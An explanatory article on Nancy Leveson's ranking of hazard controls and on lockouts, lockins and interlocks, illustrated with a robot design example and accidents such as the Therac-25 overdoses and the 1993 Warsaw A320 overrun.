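# Interlocks, lockouts and lockins in Nancy Leveson's ranking of hazard controls, and their use in thinking about limits on AI

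## How does Safeware rank the ways of dealing with a hazard?

*Safeware* (1995), by Nancy Leveson, is a textbook on designing computer-controlled systems that do not kill people or damage their surroundings. It ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least preferred: eliminating it, making it less likely, controlling it once it occurs, and minimizing the damage. Lockouts, lockins and interlocks are barriers that make a hazard less likely. Other writers have since borrowed both the ranking and the barriers in discussing limits on AI systems.

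Leveson is a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) lists her 40 years in the field, her degrees in mathematics, management and computer science, and a medal from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Her lecture notes for MIT students, *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), condense the ranking from *Safeware* and give techniques and examples for each level.

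### Hazards, accidents and risk

An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as death, injury or damage. Military engineers call it a mishap, as did Leveson in a 1986 survey of software safety. A hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. An early US Department of Defense standard, *MIL-STD-882A System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), gives the example of fuel, which is a hazard in the wrong place but not in a tank.

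The definition separates what designers can change from what they mostly cannot. For example, they can keep fuel from spilling, but they have little control over whether somebody strikes a match near a spill. So they focus most of their effort on the hazard.

A hazard can also arise when every component works as specified. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, which reuses parts of *Safeware*, describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day it received a signal of low oil in a gearbox and did so. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

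The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), the current version of the standard, defines risk as a combination of how bad an accident would be and how probable it is. In *Hazard and Risk Resolution*, lecture slides that draw on Leveson's work, the software engineer Tian (2015) splits the probability in two, so that risk depends on the chance that the hazard occurs, the chance that it then leads to an accident, and the damage the accident does.

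### The four levels

Hazard elimination means designing the system so that the hazardous state cannot arise. One technique is substitution. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) gives the example of a string trimmer, which cuts grass without a fast-spinning blade. Simplification removes parts, operating modes and interfaces, and so eliminates some unforeseen states. Leveson warns that computers make it easy to build dangerously complex systems. Decoupling makes parts less dependent on one another, so that a problem in one part sets off fewer unplanned interactions elsewhere. Designers can also remove opportunities for human error, for instance by using connectors that don't fit the wrong socket.

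Eliminating a hazard is often impossible or too expensive. The next option is hazard reduction, which makes the hazardous state less likely to arise. Designers can make a system easier to control by splitting a critical operation into small steps with feedback after each, so that an operator or a computer can correct a mistake before it does much harm. They can put barriers, such as lockouts, lockins and interlocks, in the way of dangerous states. They can also add redundancy, using either a spare that takes over when a component fails or several components that run at once and vote on the result. Redundancy helps less if a single cause can disable all the components.

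Hazard control assumes that the hazardous state will sometimes occur anyway, and aims to detect or contain it before it causes an accident. One way to do this is to limit exposure, and Leveson's example is the manufacture of nitroglycerine. Manufacturers add glycerol to a mixture of nitric and sulfuric acid, and the reaction gives off a great deal of heat. Somewhere above 30°C it can run away, which greatly raises the risk of an explosion, according to Chemistry World's *Continuous production with microreactors is not only safer but also ten times quicker*. In the traditional process, a large batch of these chemicals stayed together for one to two hours. The US patent *Nitration of glycerine* describes this long contact as a hazard that also lowered the yield. Manufacturers later moved to a small continuous reactor, which holds far less of the mixture at any moment. Leveson says the change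 cut the time the mixture spends in the reactor from 2 hours to 2 minutes.

Containment puts a vessel or a shield between the hazard and the people outside. A protection system moves the whole system to a safer state, as when a nuclear reactor shuts down. This works only if a safe state exists and there is enough time between detection and loss to reach it. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot always shut down a malfunctioning system.

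Once an accident can no longer be prevented, the only option left is damage minimization. Examples include escape routes, collapsible steering columns in cars, and blowout panels, which are weak sections of wall that give way so that an explosion vents in a chosen direction. People in an emergency may have no time to work out what is wrong, so Leveson wants them to have practiced the procedures beforehand. She also suggests that designers choose a "point of no return", after which operators stop trying to recover the system and concentrate on limiting the loss.

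### What each level changes

Leveson's 1986 survey contains a formula that makes the differences between the levels easier to see:

accident frequency = P(hazard occurs) × P(hazard leads to an accident)

Elimination reduces the probability that a hazard occurs to zero, and reduction lowers it. Control lowers the probability that the hazard leads to an accident. Damage minimization makes the accident less severe without changing either probability.

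In an invented example, a pressure tank has a 10% chance of dangerous overpressure each year. One overpressure in twenty bursts the tank, and a burst costs $10 million.

| Design (all figures invented) | P(hazard occurs) per year | P(hazard leads to an accident) | Accidents per year | Loss per accident | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | $10 million | $50,000 |
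| Elimination: a process without pressure | 0 | – | 0 | – | $0 |
| Reduction: better pressure regulation | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Control: an automatic relief system | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Damage minimization: a blast wall | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | $2 million | $10,000 |

With these numbers, reduction, control and damage minimization each cut the expected loss to a fifth, so the formula gives no general reason to prefer one of them to another. Elimination is the only exception, because once the hazard cannot occur, it doesn't matter whether the other measures work.

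The reasons for the rest of the order are practical. A designer who relies on reduction can fall back on control and damage minimization if the hazard still occurs, but one who relies on a blast wall has no fallback if it fails. Control usually depends on noticing the hazard in time. Leveson cites an estimate that in the earliest phases of a project, engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety. Protective equipment added after the design is finished usually costs more and is less effective.

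Leveson warned that the two factors in the formula may not be independent. Suppose that power failures cause half of the overpressures in the invented example, and that the relief system runs on the same power. The relief system then cannot work during those overpressures, and the accident frequency is 0.003 a year, three times the figure in the table. Real safety cases have also assumed independence. Leveson describes how engineers in nuclear power calculated very low accident probabilities by treating a disturbance in the process, a failed protection system and failed physical barriers as independent events. They justified this on the grounds that each involved different physical principles. Replacing the physical devices with software undermines that justification.

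### Passive and active safeguards

Safeguards at any level can also be passive or active. Active safeguards must detect a condition and respond to it. Passive ones protect by their presence, or fall into a safe state when they fail. For example, electromagnets hold the ballast on a bathyscaphe, a deep-diving vessel, so if the power fails, the ballast drops and the vessel surfaces. Similarly, air pressure holds air brakes off, so they engage if the line breaks.

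Leveson prefers passive safeguards where they are possible, because they rely on physical principles, while active ones rely on less dependable machinery to detect problems and recover from them. But passive safeguards tend to restrict what else the system can do, and sometimes no workable one exists.

An active safeguard tends to acquire more parts. If the system cannot fail into a safe state by itself, the hazard detector has to be extremely reliable, so engineers may add equipment that periodically simulates the hazard to test the sensor. They then need something to check that the tests are still running. Leveson remarks that each addition makes the system more complex and the protection less likely to work when needed.

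### Where the order came from

The ranking predates *Safeware* and comes from system safety, a discipline that grew out of the US ballistic missile programs of the 1950s. Leveson recounts that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of becoming operational. One silo was lost because its designers had planned the elevator's counterweights for raising a fueled missile and had not considered that the crew would have to lower it again if it wasn't fired. The mechanism failed in the last five feet of the descent. Engineers at the time mostly worked by "fly-fix-fly", investigating each accident and then removing its cause, but the Department of Defense could not accept even one accident with nuclear weapons. The Air Force issued a system safety specification in 1962, and the first edition of the military standard MIL-STD-882 followed in 1969.

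By 1977 the Department of Defense had a fixed order of precedence. Contractors were to design for minimum hazard first, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and use procedures and training only for the hazards that remained. *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition, kept essentially the same order. Leveson's 1986 survey also reported an accepted order in system safety, with warnings, procedures and training at the bottom. *Safeware* puts damage minimization at the bottom instead. Chemical engineers separately arrived at a similar first step. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* recounts that after a series of large accidents, Trevor Kletz gave the name "inherently safer design" to removing or shrinking hazards before trying to control them.

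MIL-STD-882E now has five steps, which the Department of Defense ranks by decreasing effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design or material.
2. Alter the design to lower the severity or the probability of a mishap.
3. Add engineered features or devices.
4. Provide warning devices.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The military order and Leveson's both begin with elimination. After that, the military order runs roughly from measures built into the design to measures that depend on people reading, remembering and obeying, while Leveson's follows the course of events, from before the hazard arises to after the accident. For example, a collapsible steering column could count as step two for the Department of Defense because it is a design change that lowers severity, but Leveson puts it at the bottom, with damage minimization. Her ranking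 has no separate level for warnings, which she discusses under hazard control.

The Department of Defense does not allow a hazard to be rated "Eliminated" on the basis of training or warnings, however extensive. It also says programs should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. The 2012 edition of its standard remains in use, with one set of changes from September 2023. The Department of the Air Force's May safety instruction, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, so a revision may be coming.

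### Are these priorities or strategies?

In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Roger Jensen, a safety researcher at Montana Tech, argues that people who make lists of this kind sort the available strategies into categories and then assume that the categories rank from most to least effective. Jensen would keep two separate lists. One has three priorities: eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, and use administrative methods. The other has nine strategies, each assigned to a priority, and strategies under the same priority rank equally. Five of the nine are engineering controls, including moderating the hazard, separating it from people, and making people or equipment more resistant to it. Jensen thinks a team should consider all five together and choose whatever suits the case, often more than one.

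Jensen criticizes the list in American workplace safety standards, and part of the criticism does not apply to Leveson's ranking. Her levels are stages in a sequence of events, so their order is meaningful even if it does not match their effectiveness. She and Jensen also both put elimination first. Below elimination, Jensen's objection seems right. Reduction, control and damage minimization all include engineering measures that Jensen would treat as equals, and a thick containment vessel may well protect people better than a flimsy fence, although the fence belongs to the higher level.

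The levels also overlap. Leveson classifies the nitroglycerine reactor as control because the explosive mixture spends less time in it. But the new reactor also holds less of the mixture, and her notes list keeping fewer hazardous chemicals on hand as a form of elimination. Any explosion would also be smaller, which is damage minimization. A designer can still work through the four levels in order and ask what is possible at each one, but a device's level does not determine how much it will help.

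## What are lockouts, lockins and interlocks, and how do they work?

A lockout makes it difficult or impossible to enter a dangerous state or place. A lockin makes it difficult or impossible to leave a safe state. An interlock allows an event only in the right order or under the right conditions.

### Lockouts and lockins

The simplest lockout is a fence around sharp blades, a hot surface or high-voltage equipment. Leveson also counts logical barriers as lockouts, such as a software firewall or a limit on what a program or user is allowed to do. In workplace safety, "lockout" often has a narrower meaning. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for occupational safety, uses it for shutting off a machine and locking its energy source so that nobody can switch the machine back on while someone is working on it.

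Many lockins hold people in place, as seatbelts and elevator doors do. Others hold in something harmful. A cage around an industrial robot stops anything the robot throws, and shielding contains radiation. A space suit maintains an environment a person can survive in. Lockins can also keep a quantity within limits. A speed governor prevents an engine from running too fast, and a relief valve opens before the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous.

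### What an interlock does

Leveson's course notes give three jobs that an interlock can do:

- It ensures that event A does not happen inadvertently (an "inhibit").
- It ensures that event A does not happen while condition C exists (also an inhibit).
- It ensures that event A happens before event D (a "sequencer").

Designers can prevent an inadvertent event by making it depend on a signal that is unlikely to arise by accident. Detonating a nuclear weapon, for example, requires a unique signal, and a device in the weapon accepts only that signal. The signal has to be complex enough that a damaged or overheated system is unlikely to generate it. Designers chose this approach because they could not practically protect the whole communication system against every credible accident or act of sabotage.

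Inhibits that depend on a condition are more familiar. Some cars start only when the automatic shift is in PARK. A light curtain shuts off a factory robot if someone comes near. Opening the access door on equipment with high voltage inside cuts the power.

Sequencers matter where doing the right steps in the wrong order causes harm. NIOSH's *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), which the Boeing Aerospace Company prepared, describe an accident at a foundry that had no such device. Molten metal from a cupola, a type of furnace, hit wet sand and erupted, burning three workers. The cupola had an alarm, but the foreman had not sounded it. The workers sued the manufacturer, arguing that an interlock should have kept the cupola's doors shut until the alarm had sounded. A jury found for them, and an appeals court upheld the verdicts.

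An interlock has a sensing element and an operating element. On a screw conveyor, for instance, a limit switch senses that someone has lifted the cover, and an electrical circuit stops the screw. NIOSH also describes a textile machine in which a mechanical linkage prevents anyone from raising the cover while the machine runs. An interlock that stops the machine, like the conveyor's, works only if the moving parts halt before a hand can reach them.

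A person can do the same jobs by hand, for example by switching off a press before changing each workpiece. NIOSH considers this the most practical choice for some very short tasks. For longer ones it favors interlocks, because it may be unreasonable to expect an employee to think about safety continually.

### Forcing functions

In her 1986 survey, Leveson credits earlier safety literature for the three devices. NIOSH had published its guidelines five years earlier and defined an interlock much more broadly than Leveson did, as any device that keeps a system in a safe condition without action by the operator. Its examples include fuses and pressure relief valves, and Leveson would call the valves lockins.

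The cognitive scientist Donald Norman brought lockouts, lockins and interlocks to a wider audience of designers. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) treats them as kinds of "forcing functions", which are constraints that prevent the next step if an earlier one has failed. A car that won't start without its key has a forcing function. Norman's example of a lockout is a gate on the ground floor of a stairwell. People fleeing a fire tend to run down past the exit and into the basement, where they may be trapped, and the gate interrupts them. Many people disable forcing functions that get in their way, but this gate is easy enough to open that people don't prop it open in normal use.

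Norman's lock-ins are less tied to safety than Leveson's lockins. For Norman, a lock-in keeps an operation going or stops someone from ending it too early. The standard example is the message that appears when a user tries to close a program without saving. Norman finds this so reliable that he deliberately tries to exit without saving and lets the message prompt him. He also applies the term to companies that keep customers by making their products incompatible with competitors' products, which is unrelated to preventing accidents.

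### The devices as rules on changes of state

It helps to think of each device as a rule about how a system may move from one state to another:

- Lockout: block every change that leads into a dangerous state.
- Lockin: block every change that leads out of a safe state.
- Interlock: allow a particular change only if a stated condition holds.

If every state is either safe or dangerous, leaving the safe states is the same as entering the dangerous ones, so a lockout and a lockin block exactly the same changes. For example, Leveson lists the robot cage as a lockin because it contains flying objects, but it is also a lockout because it keeps people away from the robot.

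Lockouts and lockins differ in practice when designers have not classified every state. A lockout blocks only the states they have identified as dangerous, so it won't stop a danger they failed to foresee. A lockin can, because it blocks every state they haven't identified as safe, but it restricts the system more by also blocking harmless states that nobody thought to list.

Interlocks overlap with both lockouts and lockins. An interlock whose condition is never met is a lockout. Norman calls the pin in a fire extinguisher a lockout, but it also does one of the three jobs Leveson gives interlocks by preventing inadvertent discharge.

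Sequencers and inhibits are also closely related. The sequencer rule "lower the crossing gate before the train passes" can be restated as the inhibit "no train passes while the gate is up". The first requires a record of what has happened, while the second requires only a check of the gate. If a sensor can make that check, the second is usually safer because the record may be wrong.

Like the nitroglycerine reactor, some barriers fit more than one level of the ranking. Leveson's notes list relief valves as lockins, under hazard reduction, and again as protective equipment, under hazard control. Suppose a valve opens at 8 bar. If the designers define the hazard as pressure above 10 bar, the valve prevents the hazard. If they define it as pressure above 7 bar, the same valve acts only after the hazard has arisen. A deadman switch, which stops a machine when the operator lets go, also appears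 twice, as a passive safeguard and as an interlock. Both labels can apply because one describes how the switch works and the other describes its purpose.

All the barriers should follow the general rule in Leveson's notes that it should be hard to enter a hazardous state and easy to enter a safe one. A barrier that makes a hazardous state as hard to leave as to enter can trap the system there.

### A worked example: the tile-processing robot

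Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, shows how the need for interlocks can arise during design. Her example is a mobile robot for servicing the Space Shuttle, based on a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. The robot was to inspect and waterproof about 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the Shuttle's underside. People did the waterproofing by hand, wearing heavy suits and respirators because the chemical they injected into each tile was toxic. The robot would carry its tools on an arm to reach the tiles, some of which were 4 meters above the floor, and it might tip over with the arm extended.

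The designers first try to eliminate this hazard. They could make the base so heavy that no movement of the arm could tip the robot. But a heavy base would do more damage if it hit somebody, and it would be harder for workers to push out of the way in an emergency. A long, wide base would also prevent tipping, but the robot has to fit through doors 1.1 meters wide, and the building's layout limits its length to 2.5 meters. Leveson supposes that a calculation shows that a base of this size would be stable lengthwise but not sideways.

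The designers then consider adding stabilizer legs at the sides. The legs would extend before the arm does and retract before the robot drives to its next position. They make the robot stable, but they also create two more specific hazards:

1. The arm is extended while the legs are not fully extended, so the robot may tip.
2. The base moves while the legs are extended, so the legs may damage the robot or nearby equipment.

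Leveson next asks how each command could lead to one of these hazards. A controller might give a command that is unsafe at that moment, fail to give one that is needed, or give it too early or too late. It might also stop an action too soon or continue it for too long. For example, the robot could tip if the controller retracted the legs while the arm was out, or if it stopped extending the legs before they were fully out.

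The resulting constraints set conditions on four commands. Stowing the arm and stopping the base need no conditions because they make the robot safer.

| Command | Allowed only if |
|---|---|
| Extend the arm | The legs are fully extended |
| Retract the legs | The arm is fully stowed |
| Move the base | The legs are fully retracted |
| Extend the legs | The base is stationary |
| Stow the arm | No condition |
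| Stop the base | No condition |

Each condition is an inhibit, but together they enforce a sequence. To get from one group of tiles to the next, the robot has to stow its arm, retract its legs, drive, stop, extend its legs and extend its arm again. No single condition involves both the arm and the base, but together they prevent the base from moving while the arm is out, because the arm can be out only when the legs are extended and the base cannot move until the legs are retracted.

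These conditions still leave a gap when the legs are extended and the arm is stowed, because the robot may then either extend its arm or retract its legs. If separate controllers check the conditions at the same moment, both commands could go ahead, and the arm would extend while the legs that support it retracted. So the interlock must also let only one of these commands start at a time and block the other until the movement has finished. Leveson doesn't specify how to enforce the constraints, but mentions both physical interlocks and procedures for people to follow.

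### Why the robot needs to measure its legs

The conditions refer to the real positions of the arm, legs and base, but a controller acts on its stored information about them, which Leveson calls its process model. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often occur when this model is incorrect.

It can become incorrect if the controller assumes that a command has worked. If the controller sends "extend the legs", waits a few seconds and records the legs as extended, it will miss a jammed leg. A signal that the command reached the motor wouldn't reveal the jam either, so the controller needs a sensor that measures whether the legs have extended.

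Leveson describes an explosion in a US Air Force system that had this flaw. An operator sent a command to open a relief valve, and left the backup valve closed because the lights on the control board indicated that the relief valve was open. The designers had wired the indicator to show only that a signal was present at the valve, and the valve had not moved. An earlier safety analysis had assigned a low probability to both valves failing at once, but left out the possibility that a wiring mistake could mislead the operator.

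Restarts can also make the process model incorrect. For example, the controller might shut down with the legs extended, and a worker might then retract them by hand to move the robot. If the controller restarts with its old information, it may allow the arm to extend while the legs are retracted. Leveson's solution is to set such values to "unknown" at every startup and replace them only when new measurements arrive.

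For this to work, the interlock has to treat "unknown" as a failure to meet the condition. The robot then can't extend its arm or drive until it has measured its legs. If the sensor is broken, the robot will never get that measurement, and a computer will wait forever unless its designers have set a time limit and decided what should happen next.

Old commands can be as dangerous as old measurements. During a test of a B-1A bomber, an engineer in the cockpit gave the command to close the weapons bay door while a mechanic was working on it. The mechanic had activated a mechanical inhibit, which kept the door open as intended, but the command stayed active because nobody had designed it to expire. When the work was finished several hours later and the inhibit was removed, the door closed and killed the mechanic.

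### Leveson's design rules

Leveson's first rule for interlocks is that the hazardous function should stop if the interlock fails. In the robot, a broken leg sensor should prevent the arm from extending. NIOSH describes a press that did not follow this rule. It was supposed to operate only when workers held down two buttons, which kept their hands away from the ram. In 1967 a switch in one of the controls broke, and the press came down on a worker's hand although he was pressing only the other button.

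Engineers often add a second interlock in case the first fails. NIOSH warns that this can give false assurance, because if one fails and nobody notices, the next failure can cause an injury. The design therefore needs a way to detect each interlock's failure separately.

A stricter version of Leveson's rule applies to commands in general. Commands that increase danger, such as arming a weapon, should require several inputs, and any failure should block them. There should be several ways to trigger commands that reduce danger, so that a single failed sensor or motor can't prevent the system from becoming safe. The robot, for example, would need more than one way to stow its arm.

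When an interlock stops something, operators should be told which interlock it was. Otherwise they have to search for the cause while the system stands idle. The system should also return to a safe state before it resumes, instead of continuing from where it stopped. NIOSH recommends that a person should have to reset the interlock deliberately if there is any doubt about restoring power automatically.

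Maintenance workers sometimes have to override an interlock to do their job. Leveson wants the design to prevent accidental overrides and to ensure that no override remains once the system is back in operation. Another interlock can do this, for example by preventing a protection system from being left disabled after a test. NIOSH would let only people trained in other ways of controlling the hazard switch off an interlock, and would have them check afterward that it works again.

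Each of these measures adds parts, so Leveson's warning about the growing complexity of active safeguards also applies to interlocks. The robot's legs solved one problem but required sensors, a controller and a set of interlock conditions that a heavier base would not have needed. Leveson therefore advises the designers to keep the heavier base as an option, since it may be the better solution.

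## Why do these devices fail?

Designers sometimes leave out a safeguard that earlier machines had, and workers sometimes bypass one that gets in their way. A safeguard can also rest on a wrong assumption, act on wrong information or cause harm itself. Accidents chosen as examples show how these failures happen but not how often, because investigators rarely write about the times a device worked.

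### Removed interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' records.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays but also greatly weakened them, so X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the filter was not there to weaken it.

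Manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to check the position of such equipment. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam. In the Therac-25, the Canadian state-owned company AECL replaced many of these safeguards with software checks.

In two of the accidents, both in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error meant it could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons while other settings stayed set for X-rays.

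A typical treatment dose was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The overdose estimates are uncertain because clinics that later simulated the faults got very different results.

| Place and date | Estimated overdose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm |
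| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | Died of cancer, but would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and a minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | Died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 rads in AECL's simulation | Died three weeks later |
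| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | Died of complications in April, having already had terminal cancer |

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that caused the Tyler accidents. One that students were learning to use at the University of Chicago sometimes blew fuses three times a week. After the accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error. The protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. But the circuits had also hidden the error, and AECL's engineers had reused some of the Therac-20's software in a machine without those circuits.

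Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position. AECL did not agree to add one until 1987, after four more accidents. The final repairs also included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. The blown fuses in Chicago suggest that engineers should also find out why an interlock keeps tripping, even if it works every time.

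### Bypassed guards

The best evidence on how often people disable safeguards comes from German factories. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 workplace safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the experts' answers implied that people had tampered with the safeguards on at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily. Their reasons included making their work simpler or faster. DGUV adds that in some cases maintenance was impossible without a bypass.

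A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27 percent of machines, including 10 percent where they were permanently disabled. The drop from the 2006 figure may not be a real improvement, because both figures are estimates by people who chose to answer a questionnaire. The insurers also now describe the 2006 study as one of metalworking machines, and the newer estimate for wood and metal companies was still about 40 percent.

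The respondents most often associated bypassing with troubleshooting, setup and repair, when workers need to see the machine move. About 45 percent said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, the kind that usually have interlocks. Only 15 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less. Half knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. An estimated 33 percent of machines were affected where managers tolerated bypassing, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but managers may also be more tolerant where the safeguards make the work impractical.

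The Therac-25 had something close to a built-in bypass. After many kinds of fault, the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. Stoppages were so common that operators did this routinely, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days. In Hamilton, the operator kept pressing the key while the screen showed that the patient had received no dose. Canadian regulators then told AECL to require a full reset after such faults, but AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

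Designers should reduce people's reasons for bypassing a safeguard as well as their opportunities. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, covers both. The current edition (ISO, 2024) gives guidance on minimizing the possibility that someone defeats an interlock "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A draft of that edition (ISO, 2021) has a clause on reducing the motivation to defeat interlocks and lists additional measures to make defeat harder. For key-operated interlocks, these measures include coding the keys and controlling who can copy them.

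An amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007), suggests alternative operating modes to remove the temptation to bypass the device. For instance, a machine might run slowly with its guard open so that a worker can watch it during setup. The amendment also says that the effort put into preventing a bypass should depend on how likely people are to attempt one and how dangerous it would be.

### Wrong assumptions

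An interlock can work as designed and still contribute to an accident. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit or mishandle some situation, not from coding errors like those in the Therac-25.

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. It hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

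Besides its wheel brakes, the A320 slows down with ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forward. Deploying either in flight is dangerous. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed after a reverser deployed in the air. As the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER* explains, earlier tests had not revealed how hard the aircraft would be to control, because engineers had run them only at low speed with the engines idling.

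The A320's designers therefore locked out the spoilers and reversers until the aircraft was on the ground. The computer inferred this from the landing gear. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

- **Ground spoilers:** the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
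- **Thrust reversers:** the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed.

Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked right to counter a crosswind, but by then the aircraft had a strong tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway. The computer did not release the spoilers and reversers until the left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. The wheel brakes, which depended separately on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

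The condition for opening the spoilers was partly circular. Spoilers reduce lift, which puts weight on the wheels, but the computer would not open them until there was weight on both sets of wheels or both sets were spinning fast enough. Meanwhile, the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight.

The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and found that they could still have abandoned the landing. But it also found that the crew could not override the lockout in an emergency (University of Bielefeld transcription, 1996). By a rough calculation, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 meters per second each second once the left wheels were down. At that rate, starting from the first touchdown, it would have needed about 1,990 of the remaining 2,030 meters to stop. The delay may therefore have kept it from stopping on the runway, but only because it had landed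 so fast and so far along.

Leveson's rules for dangerous and protective commands conflict when applied to an aircraft's spoilers. Opening the spoilers in flight increases the danger, so it should require several inputs, but on the runway it reduces the danger, so there should be several ways to do it. Requiring signals from both landing gears works in flight but not when the aircraft lands on one set of wheels. Designers of such a lockout need to consider both the error of letting the spoilers open in the air and the error of keeping them closed on the ground.

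### Stale or false information

A door on a B-1A bomber killed a mechanic because an old command was still active when the inhibit was removed. Leveson concludes that every input and command needs a time limit, after which the controller must stop using it.

The indicator light for the Air Force relief valve showed only that a command had arrived. According to Leveson, many other accidents have involved a similar flaw, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The remedy is to measure the effect of a command.

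Even a direct measurement can be wrong. The Therac-25's sensors measured the beam, but the strongest beams overwhelmed them, so they gave a low reading. In the March 1986 accident in Tyler, the screen showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Leveson and Turner say that engineers need to design for the worst case. For a sensor, that means either measuring the most dangerous values correctly or reporting that they are out of range.

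### Harm done by the safeguard

In one of Leveson's examples, an emergency destruct system accidentally blew up 72 French weather balloons. Such a system can limit the harm from a vehicle that has become dangerous, but a wrong command can also destroy vehicles that are working properly. The destruct command is hazardous, so it needs the same precautions as arming a weapon. These precautions make accidental destruction less likely, but they also give the system more ways to fail when somebody needs it.

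Equipment that checks other equipment can also cause trouble. In June 1980, US military headquarters received warnings of a major nuclear attack, and the military prepared to retaliate. Officers then checked the warning sensors directly and found that they had detected no missiles. Headquarters received the same false warnings three days later.

The warnings came from a message meant to confirm that the communication lines were working. It went out continuously in the same format as a real warning and reported zero missiles, until a faulty computer chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Engineers then changed the message to report only the status of the lines. Leveson's rule is that the response to such a check must be distinct from normal inputs, so that a fault in the check cannot look like a real event.

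### Shared causes and shared assumptions

Several safeguards can fail together if they depend on the same thing. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch system and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson suggests in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware*, that AECL may have combined the failure probability of the switch with those of the other interlocks. Calculations like this typically assume that failures are independent, and AECL's also left out the software. When a patient in Yakima developed an unexplained burn later that year, AECL's claim helped persuade the hospital that the machine could not be responsible.

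In the second Yakima accident, a software check failed because it depended on the software it was checking. One part of the program prepared the machine for treatment, and another checked the turntable, but only if a variable the two parts shared was not zero. The first part added one to the variable each time it ran, which it did several hundred times during setup. The variable could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th run. In January 1987, the operator gave the command to move the turntable into position just as the variable returned to zero. The program skipped the check, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for a guide light.

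A hardware interlock with its own sensor would not have depended on that variable. However, separate hardware is not always independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

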